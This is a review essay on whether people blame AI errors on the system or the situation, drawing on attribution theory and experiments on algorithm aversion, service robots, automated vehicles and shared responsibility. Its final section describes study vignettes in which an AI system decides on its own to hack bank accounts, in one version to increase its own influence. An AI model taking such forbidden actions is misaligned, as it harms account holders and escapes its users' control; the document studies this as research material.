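# Do People Blame AI Errors on the Situation or on the System's Character?

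## How people explain mistakes: the ideas from attribution theory

Attribution theory is the part of social psychology that studies how people explain events, such as why a colleague shouted or why a pupil failed an exam. The psychologist Fritz Heider laid its foundations in the mid-twentieth century, and most of it concerns human behaviour. Researchers have since used its ideas to study how people explain AI errors, meaning outputs or actions of an AI system that are wrong or harmful by the standard of the task. People may attribute such an error to what the system is like or to the circumstances it worked in.

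Suppose a company uses an AI summariser to shorten its contracts, and it drops the word "not" from the clause "the supplier may not assign this agreement without consent". The summary therefore allows the supplier to assign the agreement without consent. A user who notices the error could explain it in several ways. The summariser may be bad at handling negatives, or careless, a word people do use about software. The clause may have been surrounded by complicated exceptions that would have confused anyone, the scan may have been faint at that point, or a colleague may have asked for six words per clause, which left no room for detail. The error may also have happened by chance, since language models usually pick their words partly at random.

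### Disposition and situation

A dispositional attribution explains an event by the agent's lasting properties, such as ability, attitudes or character. A situational attribution explains it by circumstances outside the agent, such as the input, the task or other people. "Bad with negatives" and "careless" are dispositional explanations, while the faint scan, the tangled clause and the colleague's instruction are situational. The fluke is hard to classify because the randomness is inside the summariser but isn't a lasting flaw in it.

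The distinction goes back to Heider, who wrote in 1958 that ordinary people trace the result of an action to "factors within the person and factors within the environment". Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, a review of research on how people misjudge one another, compare this reasoning to that of an observer who sees a balloon rise, subtracts what the wind contributed, and credits the rest to the helium inside. This reasoning leads to what psychologists call the discounting principle, which says that an observer should not infer anything about a person when the situation is enough to explain what they did. For example, if the scan of the contract was illegible, the missing "not" is poor evidence about the summariser.

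This reasoning doesn't depend on the agent being human. In 1944 Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short animation of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle. According to Simply Psychology's *Attribution Theory*, a student reference page, 33 of the 34 observers who were asked only to write down what happened described a social drama, with the large triangle as a bully. People who attribute character to a triangle can easily attribute carelessness to an AI summariser.

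### Kelley's covariation model

Heider left open how an observer should choose between the person and the environment. Harold Kelley proposed a method in 1967, and drew his work on the subject together in *The processes of causal attribution* (1973). His principle is that an effect belongs to whatever it varies with: the cause that is there when the effect occurs and missing when it does not. McArthur (1972), in *The How and What of Why*, put the model to an early test using sentences such as "John laughs at the comedian". The observer needs three kinds of information:

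- Consensus: do other people laugh at this comedian too?
- Distinctiveness: does John laugh at this comedian only, or at nearly all of them?
- Consistency: has John laughed at this comedian on other occasions?

In the AI case, the summariser takes John's place and the contract clause takes the comedian's. Consensus depends on how other summarisers, or human readers, handle the same clause. Distinctiveness depends on how this summariser handles other documents, and consistency depends on what happens when the user runs the same contract again.

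Suppose the user gives the clause to three rival tools and all of them keep the "not", so consensus is low. She finds negatives missing from last month's summaries of a lease and some board minutes, so distinctiveness is low. She runs the contract again and the word disappears again, so consistency is high. In Kelley's model, this pattern points to the system as the cause.

Suppose instead that the rival tools also drop the word, as does a trainee reading the page in a hurry (high consensus). The summariser makes no mistakes on any other document (high distinctiveness), but it fails on this clause every time she tries (high consistency). In this case, the clause is at fault.

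If she instead runs the contract through the tool ten more times and it keeps the "not" every time, the error's consistency is low. Under the model, she would then attribute the error to passing circumstances, whatever the other tools and other documents show.

McArthur analysed the answers of 87 Yale undergraduates. Each read sixteen one-sentence reports of something a person had done, one of which was an error ("George translates the sentence incorrectly"). For 64 of the students, statements indicating high or low consensus, distinctiveness and consistency followed each report; the other 23 saw only the reports. All then chose a cause for each action: the person, the thing the person responded to, the circumstances, or a combination. Their choices broadly followed Kelley's predictions, but according to Simply Psychology, consistency counted for most and consensus for by far the least.

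If users treat AI in the same way, they will give too little weight to other tools' failures on the same clause, which are good evidence that the clause is hard. They may also never check whether other tools failed. McArthur pointed out that her questionnaire gave people the information, so it could not show whether they would look for it themselves. Most people who meet an AI error have seen it once, in one document, with one tool. In *A closer examination of causal inference*, Orvis, Cunningham and Kelley (1975) assumed that people expect evidence to fit one of the three standard patterns, which point to the person, the stimulus or the circumstances. On that assumption, a user with a single piece of the pattern could fill in the rest, and her explanation of the error would then depend largely on what she expects of software.

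McArthur also asked how likely the person was to behave in related ways. In her example, a man takes three helpings of dessert. People who attribute this to his greed will expect him to overeat other foods, while people who attribute it to the dessert will expect him to ask for the recipe. Consensus, distinctiveness and consistency each shifted the students' expectations as well as their explanations. Similarly, a user who decides that the summariser is bad with negatives is also predicting how it will handle documents she has not opened yet.

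### Weiner's three dimensions

Kelley's category of "circumstances" includes both internal and external causes. If John laughs on one night only, the reason may be a free drink or his own good mood. Weiner (1985), in *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, dealt with this by classifying each cause along three dimensions. Locus is whether people see the cause as inside or outside the agent. Stability is whether they expect the cause to persist, so that the same error would recur. Controllability is whether someone could have prevented or changed the cause.

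Psychologists added each dimension after locus because the existing scheme grouped unlike causes together. In 1971 Weiner and his colleagues observed that some internal causes, such as aptitude, are stable, while others, such as mood, change. The same is true of external causes. A rower may cross a lake easily because the lake is narrow, which will still be true tomorrow, or because of the wind, which may change. The dimension of controllability came from a difference that the psychologist Rosenbaum noticed a year later. Fatigue and temporary effort are both internal and unstable, but people can decide to try harder and cannot decide to stop being tired.

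Weiner acknowledged that a scheme theorists derive by reasoning may exist only in their own minds. He therefore tabulated seven studies that had looked for structure in how ordinary people sort or rate causes, mostly with statistical methods such as factor analysis. Locus appeared in nearly all of them, and stability and some form of control appeared in most.

Internal causes are not always stable. If a translator makes a mistake because she is exhausted, the cause is internal, but it is gone after a night's sleep. The nearest equivalent in an AI summariser is an unlucky random choice of words. External causes can also be stable, as when a badly drafted template causes the same trouble every time a company uses it.

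In practice people often don't separate the two. Weiner discusses a study by Anderson in which people rated 63 common causes of success and failure, and the ratings on the three dimensions rose and fell together. He explains that people readily attribute outcomes to traits, which they see as both internal and stable. He also concedes that people can classify the same cause differently. Ability seems fixed to someone who thinks of it as a gift, but changeable to someone who thinks it is learned. Effort seems temporary until the observer decides that the pupil is lazy. Similarly, one user would see the summariser's trouble with negatives as permanent, while another, who knows that the vendor replaces the model every few months, would see it as temporary.

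People expect a failure to happen again if they attribute it to a stable cause, and they hold someone more responsible for it if that person could have controlled the cause. *A Systematic Review of Teachers' Causal Attributions* (Wang and Hall, 2018), which covers 79 studies of schoolteachers, describes early scenario research in which able pupils who failed for lack of effort received the harshest punishment. Pupils who tried but failed for lack of ability were punished less harshly. Effort and ability are both internal to the pupil, but people blame pupils mainly for lack of effort, which the pupils could have changed.

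In a later review, *The Contributions of an Attribution Approach to Emotion and Motivation*, Weiner calls the findings on the three dimensions and their links to emotion and expectation "definitively replicable". That is a little strong, because in at least some classroom data, students' expectations followed locus and controllability more closely than stability.

For the missing "not", the scheme works out as follows. The last two columns are predictions from Weiner's theory.

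| Explanation | Locus | Stability | Controllability | Blame | Same error again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The summariser handles negatives badly and its maker knew | Inside | Stable | The maker could have fixed it | Heavy, on the system and its maker | Yes, in any document |
| An unlucky random choice of words | Inside | Unstable | Hardly anyone could have prevented it | Light | Seldom |
| The contract template buries the "not" among exceptions | Outside | Stable | The drafter could have written it plainly | On the drafter | Yes, with that template |
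| A colleague made a faint scan in a hurry | Outside | Unstable | The colleague could have scanned it again | On the colleague | No |

The locus of a cause determines what people blame, and they blame it more when the cause was controllable. Whether they expect the error to happen again depends only on the cause's stability. A user who faults the template and a user who faults the summariser disagree about what is to blame, but both expect to see the error again because they see its cause as stable.

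### What people do when the situation is plain to see

The best-known evidence that people reason in a less orderly way than Kelley and Weiner describe comes from *The Attribution of Attitudes* (Jones and Harris, 1967). In its first experiment, 51 students at Duke University read an essay of about 200 words on Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's answer in a politics exam. The essay was either for Castro or against him. The exam question, which the readers also saw, either let the writer choose a side or assigned one. Readers then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (extremely anti-Castro) to 70 (extremely pro-Castro).

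When the writer had chosen a side freely, readers gave the pro-Castro writer an average of 59.62 and the anti-Castro writer 17.38, which is a reasonable difference. When the exam question had dictated the side, the essay was almost no evidence of the writer's opinions, so the two averages should have been close. They were 44.10 and 22.87, so removing the writer's choice reduced the gap by only about half.

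Jones and Harris worried that some readers had missed the instruction or had not believed it. They repeated the experiment with the essay presented as an opening speech for a college debate, reasoning that readers would know debaters argue for things they do not believe. When the team's adviser had assigned the side, the averages were still 41.33 and 23.74. Inattention does not explain this, since readers of the assigned pro-Castro speech rated the debater's freedom at only 2.08 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Having readers first write an assigned essay themselves had no systematic effect. A third experiment, with taped speeches on racial segregation and a list of ready-made arguments for the speaker to use, gave the same general result.

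In the first experiment, readers' estimates varied far more for the assigned pro-Castro essay than in any other condition. Some readers dismissed the essay almost entirely because of the instruction, and others took it nearly at face value. Jones and Harris also thought the effect had a limit. Their writers had to take a side but could choose their own arguments. If the writers had been given a finished text to read aloud, Jones and Harris would have expected no difference. The summariser with a faint scan is in a similar middle position, because the scan limits what it can get right without determining the sentence it produces.

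The basic result is easy to reproduce. Carleton College has run a version about school vouchers with its students for more than twenty years, and most of the students still believe that the writers favour the side the instructor assigned.

### Correspondence bias and the "fundamental attribution error"

Psychologists now use the term "correspondence bias" for the tendency to infer that behaviour reflects the agent's disposition even when the situation forced it. Many textbooks use the term interchangeably with "fundamental attribution error", a phrase Lee Ross introduced in 1977. Gilbert and Malone distinguish the two. Ross's phrase referred to the habit of underestimating how powerful situations are. The correspondence bias is the unwarranted conclusion about the person, which people can reach in at least four ways.

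People judging a mistake may not know about the situation behind it. In a quiz experiment by Ross, Amabile and Steinmetz, some players wrote questions from their own stock of obscure knowledge and others had to answer them. Onlookers judged the questioners to be cleverer, because the advantage of choosing the questions was hard to see. Similarly, a user who never sees the scan an AI system was given can't tell whether the scan contributed to the error.

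People may know about the situation but underestimate its effect, which is what Ross meant by the fundamental attribution error. For example, a user who has seen that a scan is poor may still think any decent program would have handled it.

Knowing about the situation can even strengthen judgments about character. Snyder and Frankel showed people a silent film of a woman in an interview. Viewers who were told beforehand that the topic was sex read more anxiety into her ambiguous behaviour than viewers who were told it was politics, and so judged her to be a more anxious person. Similarly, a user who has heard that the scan is poor might read mistakes into a summary that is only clumsy.

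Finally, people may know the circumstances behind someone's behaviour but be too busy to take them into account. Gilbert, Pelham and Krull had viewers watch a nervous-looking woman who, according to the subtitles, was discussing either her sexual fantasies or her hobbies. Viewers with nothing else to do made allowance for the embarrassing topic, but those who had to memorise the list of topics did not, even though the list was the information they needed. People seem to judge the person first, and easily, then correct for circumstances, which takes effort. This should interest anyone who employs overseers to check an AI system's work and step in when it fails, because overseers tend to be busy.

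Underestimating the situation does not always produce the bias, and people sometimes err in the opposite direction. In a 1958 study by Strickland, supervisors gave their own monitoring too much credit for a worker's honest performance, and so gave the worker's honesty too little. Researchers also disagree about whether the bias is an error at all. On one account, readers draw a reasonable conclusion from what they assume about the strength of the instruction.

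### How firm the human baseline is

Studies of AI errors often compare judgements of machines with judgements of people, so interpreting them requires knowing how people judge each other. A standard claim, presented in textbooks with more certainty than it deserves, is the actor-observer asymmetry, on which people explain their own behaviour by the situation and other people's by character. Bertram Malle's 2006 meta-analysis found almost no overall effect, and the average was zero once he corrected for possible publication bias. A handful of supportive studies had been famous for decades, while many with null or opposite results had gone unnoticed. The asymmetry did hold for negative events, and reversed for positive ones. Errors are negative events, so the asymmetry may still be relevant here, but these findings are a reason to distrust any general rule about how people explain behaviour.

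Malle's result does not undermine the essay experiments, because they compare observers' judgments with a logical standard rather than with actors' judgments. Gilbert and Malone warn, however, that social psychologists choose situations whose influence on behavior will surprise people, so experiments like these show that observers can make mistakes but not how often they do.

Attribution studies often ask whether something about the person or something about the situation caused a behaviour. Nearly all behaviour has causes of both kinds, so critics liken the question to asking whether a golf ball rolled across the green because it was round or because somebody hit it. Similarly, an AI summariser that drops a "not" does so because of both how it works and what the user gave it. A rating scale that makes people choose between the two kinds of cause may record little more than their habits of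 speech. A study in which people blame "the AI" on such a scale is much more informative if it includes a human who makes the same error in the same circumstances.

### Four views of AI errors

Research on AI errors supports four different views of what people do with these explanations:

- People treat an AI error as a fixed trait of the system and expect more of the same, which is one explanation of algorithm aversion, the habit of avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err even where it does better than a person.
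- People look past the system and blame the humans and circumstances around it, such as the developer, the operator or a bad input.
- People judge human-like AI much as they judge other people, and carry over the same biases.
- The split between character and situation does not fit machines, and people who have to choose between the two give answers that mean less than they appear to.

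## The view that people treat an AI error as a fixed trait of the system

If people treat AI errors as fixed traits, a user who finds that a summariser left "not" out of a scanned contract will decide that it is bad with negatives and stop giving it contracts. One mistake is enough to convince her, and she gives little weight to how faint the scan was. Some users may also expect other AI systems to fail, which researchers call algorithmic transference.

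People have some reason to judge software this way, even if they are more lenient with each other. They know from experience that people make mistakes when tired or upset, but software is never tired or upset. A company may also run identical copies of a program for thousands of customers, so it's natural to assume that an error made once will happen again.

To support this view, researchers would have to show that people blame a machine for its behaviour even when the situation explains that behaviour, and that they expect the machine to fail the same way again. There is some evidence of both, mostly from studies of humanoid robots.

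### A robot with an assigned opinion

Edwards and Edwards (2022), in *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?*, ran a version of Jones and Harris's essay experiment in which some of the speakers were robots. They recruited 267 American adults online and analysed the answers of 231, excluding people who failed the checks or opposed legal medical marijuana, the subject of the speeches. Each participant watched a one-minute video of either a graduate research assistant or Pepper, a humanoid robot made by SoftBank, arguing for or against legalisation. Both speakers used the same scripts. About nine in ten Americans favour legalisation, so arguing for it was the popular position. Participants learned whether the speaker had chosen the position or been assigned it, then rated what the speaker truly believed, from 1 (opposes legalisation) to 7 (supports it).

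Participants gave the human an average of 5.52 after the popular speech and 3.89, close to neutral, after the unpopular one. They gave the robot 5.78 and 2.56, a gap about twice as wide. Most of the difference between human and robot came from the unpopular speech. Participants were also more confident that they knew the robot's real attitude (4.95 out of 7) than the human's (4.42).

These averages combine chosen and assigned speeches. Telling participants that the position was assigned did not significantly narrow the gap between the two ratings. This is a little odd, because it narrowed the gap by about half in Jones and Harris's first experiment. Some participants may have missed the instruction. Edwards and Edwards checked whether people remembered which side the speaker took, but not whether they remembered who had chosen it. At least some people who watched the robot did notice, because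 they formed a better overall impression of a robot that had to give the unpopular speech (4.71 out of 7) than of one that chose to (3.90). Participants made no such allowance for the human. The assignment therefore improved their general opinion of the robot without changing what they thought it believed.

The experiment's main limit is that the robot gave a speech and did not make an error. Deciding that a robot opposes legalisation is different from deciding that it is bad at its job. Edwards and Edwards also doubt that their participants were ignoring the situation, since people may see a robot's programming as both its situation and its attitude. Even so, participants drew a stronger conclusion about the robot than about a human in the same circumstances.

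### Expecting the failure to happen again

In the first experiment of *Robots or frontline employees?* (Belanche, Casaló and colleagues, 2020), 331 Americans read a scenario about a hotel reception, with a picture of either a human receptionist or the robot Pepper. The service went either well or badly, and participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely a similar situation was to happen again at the hotel.

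When the service went well, the average was 6.38 for both receptionists. When it went badly, it was 6.21 for the robot and 5.68 for the employee. Participants thus expected the employee's bad service to be less lasting than good service, but they made much less of a distinction for the robot. In a second experiment, 229 people read about a waiter's failure in a restaurant. The result was similar, with averages of 6.09 for robots and 5.43 for a human. The difference was smaller when the scenario described a robot that could learn.

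This evidence bears more directly on the view, because it concerns the stability of the cause. But the questions were about the hotel, not the receptionist. A returning guest will probably meet the same robot but may well meet a different employee, so the higher rating for the robot could reflect how hotels are staffed rather than a belief about the robot's abilities. The difference was also only about half a point, and participants thought the employee's failure was fairly likely to recur too.

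Belanche and colleagues also found that, after the hotel failure, participants placed less responsibility on the robot than on the employee (3.09 against 3.95 out of 5), and more on the hotel. This result favours the rival view that people blame the humans around the system rather than the system itself. It is compatible with the stability ratings, since a guest can blame the management and still expect poor service for as long as the hotel keeps a poor robot.

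### Algorithm aversion

Participants lose nothing by harshly rating a robot in a story, but they bet money in the experiments that provide the best-known evidence that people give up on a system after seeing its mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five such experiments, which used statistical forecasting models much simpler than today's AI systems.

In the first experiment, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer and forecast how well real past students had done compared with their classmates. One group first saw fifteen of the model's forecasts and the true results. Another group made fifteen forecasts of their own and saw how they had done, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own on ten more students, earning a dollar for each forecast within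 five percentiles of the truth.

The model would have earned participants an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. But people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it forecast better than they did. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly deter them from using their own forecasts.

Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when 1,036 people forecast how American states ranked by airline passengers, and again when 354 people chose between the model and a stranger. In the airline task, people made nearly twice as much error as the model. Across the five experiments, 83% of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to bet on it. The effect was not always large. Among people in the airline task who thought the model was more likely than they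 were to make a perfect forecast, 55% of those who had seen it perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

Dietvorst and colleagues give the example of a driver who would usually shrug off choosing a bad route to work, but may stop trusting a GPS that makes the same mistake. In their second experiment, participants rated themselves better than the model at learning from mistakes (3.91 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no difference) and at improving with practice (3.85). This belief comes close to seeing the model's faults as fixed, and it is a fair judgement of a fixed formula. But the questions were exploratory, and the researchers did not test whether the belief explained how participants bet.

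Researchers have since questioned whether people avoid algorithms by default. General reluctance to accept AI now looks small and seems to be shrinking, and many people will readily follow an algorithm they have not seen fail. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) is a meta-analysis of 32 experiments on reducing aversion to algorithms.

The narrower claim that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err has held up better, but the effect may not be specific to algorithms. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, a 2026 conference paper by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, describes four experiments on mistakes that even people with little expertise confidently recognise. These mistakes put participants off more than equally wrong ones that were harder to spot, both with a forecasting model and with a large language model on a reasoning task.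 A direct replication of an influential earlier study suggested that blatant mistakes contributed to the aversion found in that study too.

In two of the experiments, Müller-Trede and colleagues also had participants watch another person make the blatant mistake. Participants then avoided that person much as they avoided the algorithm. One explanation is that people take a blatant mistake as a sign of incompetence whoever makes it. If so, they treat both AI and human errors as traits.

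In some settings, people react less harshly to machines. Merkle (2019), in *Customer Responses to Service Robots*, had 120 students check in at a mock hotel reception with either a human employee or a Pepper robot secretly controlled by an operator. In half the sessions, the receptionist admitted to a mistake that had cost the student a suite. Students in these sessions rated their satisfaction at 4.69 out of 7 if they had dealt with the robot and 2.41 if they had dealt with the employee. *When Algorithms Fail* (2021) reports marketing experiments on brands whose algorithms cause harm. Consumers forgave the algorithms more readily than they forgave humans, according to the American Marketing Association's summary, *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021).

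Neither result rules out a dispositional attribution, since a guest can be amused by a robot, or feel sorry for it, and still expect it to lose the next booking. But the results make it hard to argue that people are simply less tolerant of machines.

### Whether broken expectations explain the aversion

Someone who expects a machine to be perfect will be disappointed by its first mistake, and may stop using it without any idea why it failed. So even if everyone showed algorithm aversion, that would not prove that people see errors as traits.

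Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments expected too much of the model. In the larger airline experiment, people who had seen no forecasts thought the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only about 6 right. In the admissions task, people who had seen no forecasts thought 47% of the model's forecasts would fall within five percentiles of the truth. People who had seen only the model perform estimated 28%. The average payouts imply that the true figure was about 18%, so seeing the model's mistakes made people's estimates more accurate.

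People who had seen only the model perform had not learned how inaccurate they were themselves. They thought 33% of their forecasts would be close enough, when the true figure was about 14%. They could therefore end up betting on themselves, the worse forecaster, just because they had seen only the model's record. But this can't be the whole explanation, because people who saw both records still gave the model a higher estimate than themselves (37% against 32%), and people who had seen the model perform mostly bet against it.

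Jones-Jang and Park (2023), in *How do people react to AI failure?*, tested the role of expectations with written scenarios. In their first experiment, 541 Americans read about a patient who died after brain surgery or a jury that ruled against the reader in a lawsuit. The surgeon or jury was either human or an "AI Robot". Participants rated the human decisions as fairer (2.72 out of 5, against 2.28 for the AI). They also thought the AI had performed less consistently, which Jones-Jang and Park interpret as disappointment in a machine that people expect to be reliable. Their statistical model left most of the difference in fairness unexplained, with perceived inconsistency accounting for 0.10 of the 0.44 points. Participants also thought the AI had less control over the outcome and judged it more leniently for that, which reduced the difference by 0.03 points.

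The second experiment is better evidence. A new group of 599 people read that they had lost a lawsuit or been turned down for a job after experts had put their chances of success at either 97% or 50%. Participants judged the human and the AI about equally fair when the chances were 50%. At 97%, they judged the AI more harshly, while their opinion of the human hardly changed.

Jones-Jang and Park conclude that people punish AI for falling short of perfection. But the 97% was the applicant's chance of getting the job, not the AI's rate of correct decisions. If experts are nearly certain that someone will get a job, a rejection looks much more like a mistake, and one that other judges would not have made. In Kelley's model, people attribute such low-consensus behavior to the decision-maker. The result therefore fits a dispositional attribution about as well as it fits a broken expectation of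 perfection.

Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021), in *To err is human, not algorithmic*, compared a wider range of reactions. Participants read about John, who was struggling financially and was refused a job or a mortgage because either an algorithm or a human made a mistake. The table gives the average ratings, on scales from 1 to 5, of the 709 people in the analysis.

| Reaction to the error | Algorithm | Human |
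|---|---|---|
| The error is acceptable | 2.59 | 2.81 |
| Stop using it / fire the person | 3.38 | 2.44 |
| Improve it / train the person | 4.64 | 4.17 |
| Blame | 3.38 | 3.81 |
| Accountability | 3.23 | 3.85 |
| Forgiveness | 2.47 | 2.75 |

The largest difference is that participants were more willing to get rid of the algorithm than to fire the human. This does not by itself show that people think algorithms can't be fixed, because firing someone takes away their income, which is a good reason to hesitate even if they are incompetent. Participants also wanted the algorithm improved more than they wanted the human trained, so they can't have thought its fault was beyond repair.

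Some participants also read that such algorithms usually make fewer mistakes than humans, while others read that they make about as many. Both groups reacted to the error in much the same way. If disappointed expectations caused the harsh reactions, participants should have reacted more harshly to the algorithm with the better reputation. Renier and colleagues suggest that people may think an algorithm that makes a mistake is simply "broken". In Weiner's terms, being broken is an internal cause that lasts until someone fixes it, so this would be a dispositional attribution. But the researchers did not measure whether people thought this. They did ask a related question, how often the decision-maker made such mistakes, but they compared the answers for hiring and lending (34% and 28%) rather than for algorithms and humans.

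Both explanations could be true of the same person. A surprising failure may prompt someone to look for a cause, and they may decide it is a defect in the system. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to record what people expect before an error and ask them afterwards whether that particular system would make the same error again, but none of these experiments did both.

### Whether a difficult situation excuses a machine

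If people see a machine's errors as fixed traits, difficult circumstances should do little to excuse them. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) tested this in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, using stories about drivers whose mistakes led to crashes. In the first experiment, 198 people each read six stories in which the driver was either a human or an automated vehicle and the situation was either simple or complex. The second experiment, with 317 people and five stories each, added novel situations, which a driver would seldom have met before, such as having to cross the central line illegally to pass a stationary vehicle.

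People blamed both human and machine drivers less when the situation was more difficult. In the second experiment, average blame across both kinds of driver was about 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. People evidently take circumstances into account when they judge a machine, at least when a story spells them out. This is evidence against any version of the view in which people ignore the situation altogether.

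Participants blamed the machine driver more than the human driver overall for the same mistakes, although in the second experiment the difference was inconclusive for simple situations. This is the reverse of what Renier and colleagues found for hiring and lending. Participants also rated the same situations as more difficult for a machine driver than for a human one, so by the discounting principle they should have blamed the machine less. One possible reason is that when a machine has trouble with a situation that a human could handle, people see this as a weakness of the machine. Someone who thinks any competent driver could have passed the stationary vehicle will not see it as much of an excuse.

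Franklin and colleagues also asked participants whether they had thought a mistake was going to happen. Participants expected mistakes slightly more from machines (5.35) than from humans (5.02), which counts against the idea that they blamed the machines because they had expected them to be perfect. The evidence is weak because participants answered after reading several stories about crashes, which may have influenced their answers. Franklin and colleagues leave open the possibility that people demand more of machine drivers than of human drivers even though they expect less of them. People would then blame the machine more without believing that it would make the same mistake again.

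## The view that people blame the humans and circumstances around the system

On this view, people treat an AI error as something that humans let happen. When an AI summariser drops a "not" from a contract, the office manager asks who sent out the summary without checking it. That employee may blame the colleague who asked for six words per clause, or the vendor that sold the tool to law firms. Neither the manager nor the employee shows much interest in the summariser itself.

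People have a reason to look for a human to blame, since software can't pay damages or lose its job. But holding someone responsible for an error is different from thinking that they caused it. The manager may believe that the summariser is bad with negatives and still blame the employee for trusting it. So a study in which people hold humans responsible doesn't by itself show that they attribute the error to circumstances.

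"Responsibility" also has several meanings. Porter, Ryan and Morgan (2025) warn in *Unravelling responsibility for AI* that discussions of where responsibility lies will be unfocused, and possibly misguided, unless people understand what the word means. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of bail decisions, participants gave AI programs and humans similar amounts of causal responsibility, blame and liability. But they gave humans more responsibility in other senses, and praised them considerably more.

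### Sharing a job with an AI

Some of the clearest support for this view comes from experiments about bank loans. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 people from an online panel. Participants read about a two-member team that processed loan applications. One member was always human, either the participant or somebody else. The other was an AI system in half the stories and a second human in the rest. An internal audit found that the team had made a mistake, but the story did not indicate which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two with sliders from 0 to 100, where 100 assigned all of it to the member who was always human.

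The table gives the average share that participants assigned to that first human.

| The team's mistake | First human | Paired with an AI | Paired with a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending (Study 1) | The participant | 48 | 41 |
| Falsified financial information (Study 2) | Somebody else | 65 | 51 |
| Wrong file numbers (Study 2) | Somebody else | 65 | 54 |
| Loans that applicants could not repay (Study 3) | The participant | 59 | 48 |
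| Discriminatory lending (Study 4) | Somebody else | 64 | 55 |
| Discriminatory lending (Study 4) | The participant | 56 | 45 |

Working with an AI rather than a human colleague raised the human's share of responsibility in every comparison, by about 10 points on average. It did so as much for a trivial filing error as for fraud, and even when participants had to take the extra responsibility themselves, which people usually avoid. Participants with a human colleague gave themselves less than half of the responsibility in all three first-person comparisons. In Study 4, they also gave themselves less than they gave "Jo", the employee in the third-person version, but working with an AI raised their own share and Jo's by about the same amount.

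Nyilasy and colleagues explain the result by arguing that people see an AI system as a constrained implementer that follows its instructions, stays within its guardrails and pursues the objective someone gave it. On their account, observers blame the human when something goes wrong because the human can question or override a recommendation. This resembles the discounting principle, because the constraints seem to explain what the AI did.

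In Study 2, participants also rated which team member had more autonomy, placing the human at about 71 out of 100 when the partner was an AI and 53 when it was another human. They held the human 12.2 points more responsible when the partner was an AI, and the difference in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 of those points. The results did not support two other explanations. Participants did not feel that an AI colleague threatened their self-worth more than a human one did, and although they saw less of a mind in the AI, this did not predict how they divided responsibility.

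The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Participants rated autonomy just after responsibility, using the same kind of slider between the same two parties, so a general tendency to favour one end could have linked the answers. The slider also forced a trade-off, so participants couldn't record that they thought the employee and the AI were both fully at fault. And since participants divided responsibility, their answers don't show whether they thought the human had caused the mistake or had only failed to catch it.

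The effect may also be much smaller when a human clearly makes the final decision. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants divided responsibility between people who had followed advice to act selfishly and their advisers. On the scale, 50 was an equal split and higher numbers put more responsibility on the adviser. The average was 37.8 for human advisers and 35.7 for AI advisers, so the decision-maker kept most of the responsibility either way. Participants also punished people who had followed an AI's advice about as much as those who had followed a human's. A difference in stated responsibility may therefore not change how people treat those involved.

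### Who chose the harmful action

Nyilasy and colleagues measured beliefs about autonomy but did not vary autonomy itself. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) varied it in five experiments based on one story. A man called Henry Brown uses a popular AI system, the system hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. Participants rated how much Brown and the AI had each caused the outcome, and how much each was to blame. They rated Brown and the AI on separate 0–100 scales, so they could give both a high score.

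In the first experiment, Brown asked the AI only to "generate money quickly", and it settled on hacking on its own. The 50 participants rated the AI 80.4 as a cause and Brown 42.2, and the ratings for blame were similar (78.4 and 45). This looks like the reverse of the lending result.

The second experiment, with about 160 people, had three versions. Brown either ordered the AI to break into the accounts, made the same vague request as before, or only told the AI about his political ambitions. In the last version, the AI concluded that money would increase its own influence and set out to get some. The third experiment swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. The table gives the average ratings from both experiments.

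| What happened | Human as cause | AI as cause | Blame on human | Blame on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ordered the hack, AI carried it out | 82.0 | 62.2 | 86.8 | 47.5 |
| Human asked for money, AI chose to hack | 50.9 | 79.5 | 49.7 | 73.8 |
| AI chose both the goal and the hack | 48.1 | 78.2 | 49.4 | 73.2 |
| AI ordered the hack, human carried it out | 84.4 | 56.3 | 87.1 | 57.3 |
| AI asked for money, human chose to hack | 92.7 | 27.4 | 93.9 | 25.9 |

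Participants saw Brown as the main cause when he set both the goal and the means, even though the AI did the hacking, but they saw the AI as the main cause when it chose the means. Letting the AI choose the goal too made no difference, so people seem to care more about who decided on the harmful act than about how free the AI was in general.

Participants also judged cause and blame differently. They rated an AI that hacked on Brown's orders only 20 points below him as a cause but 39 points below him for blame. They evidently thought the AI had done a good deal to bring about the losses but did not deserve much blame for them.

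Brown's character changed along with the AI's autonomy. He was a malicious user in the version where he ordered the hack, but his vague request was innocent, so some of the difference must be due to his bad intentions. Swapping the roles allows a comparison between a human and an AI that each carried out an order to hack. The human scored 84.4 as a cause and 87.1 for blame, compared with 62.2 and 47.5 for the AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people expect a human to be able to refuse. A human who goes along with the order therefore seems to share its purpose, while an AI seems only to comply.

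The fifth experiment described the AI in more detail, as a language model that planned the steps and a separate tool that carried them out. The added detail hardly changed the ratings when Brown had ordered the hack. When the AI had chosen it, participants rated the tool at 78.4 as a cause, the language model at 68.7 and Brown at 25.0, half his rating when the AI was described as a single system. People who hear more about how a system works may therefore focus less on its user. For this reason alone, an engineer's account of an error could lead to a different verdict than a newspaper's.

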